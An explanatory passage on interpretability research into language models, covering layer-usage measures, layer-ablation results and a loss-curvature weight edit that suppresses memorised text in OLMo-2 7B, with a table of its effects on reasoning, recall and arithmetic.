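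Chen and colleagues compared different responses to the same questions, whereas Hu and colleagues compared averages across tasks, so their findings do not directly contradict each other. But the results also depend on the measure. According to *Do Agents Think Deeper?* (2026), the model Minimax-M2 uses between 26% and 47% of its layers by one measure and between 89% and 100% by others. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) instead removes layers and observes what fails. Early layers mattered most for retrieval, and middle and late layers for reasoning, though the results varied with the model and the scoring method.

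Removing a layer tests whether the model's output depends on it. The layer at which a prediction settles doesn't measure how much computation the model did or how much it needed, because the model runs every layer for every token, whether the prediction settles at layer 5 or layer 35.

### Separating weights by loss curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for memorisation in a model's weights. Curvature measures how sharply the model's loss rises as the weights move in a given direction. For a single memorised passage, some directions are very sharply curved, because a slight change to the weights ruins the recitation. These directions differ from passage to passage, so they look almost flat when curvature is averaged over many texts. Directions that the model uses for many texts remain curved.

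The team estimated the average curvature of OLMo-2 7B from about 20 million tokens, then removed the flattest directions from parts of three of its layers. Before the edit, the model could exactly complete nearly all of a set of memorised training passages, but afterwards it could complete 3.4% of them. The edit had very different effects on other tasks.

| Task | Performance after the edit, as a share of the original |
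|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The order mostly fits a scale from recall to reasoning, but arithmetic is closer to recitation than factual recall is. On one GSM8K problem, the edit damaged the model's calculation but left its plan for the solution intact. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly found that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but then added these up to 220 instead of 260.

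Merullo and colleagues suggest that a model of this size may have memorised many arithmetic problems, or that it may calculate with precise mechanisms that few other texts use, which would also look flat in the average. Their results cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the method measures how widely the model uses a part of its weights, and a rarely used method of calculation can look the same as a stored answer. The method does not measure how much computation the model did or needed.

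One of the arithmetic tests used addition and subtraction of two-digit numbers. There are only 90 × 90 × 2 = 16,200 such problems, few enough for a model to memorise. Longer random sums would be more informative because there are too many to memorise. If the unedited model could solve them and the edited one could not, the edit would have damaged a method of calculation and not just memorised answers.
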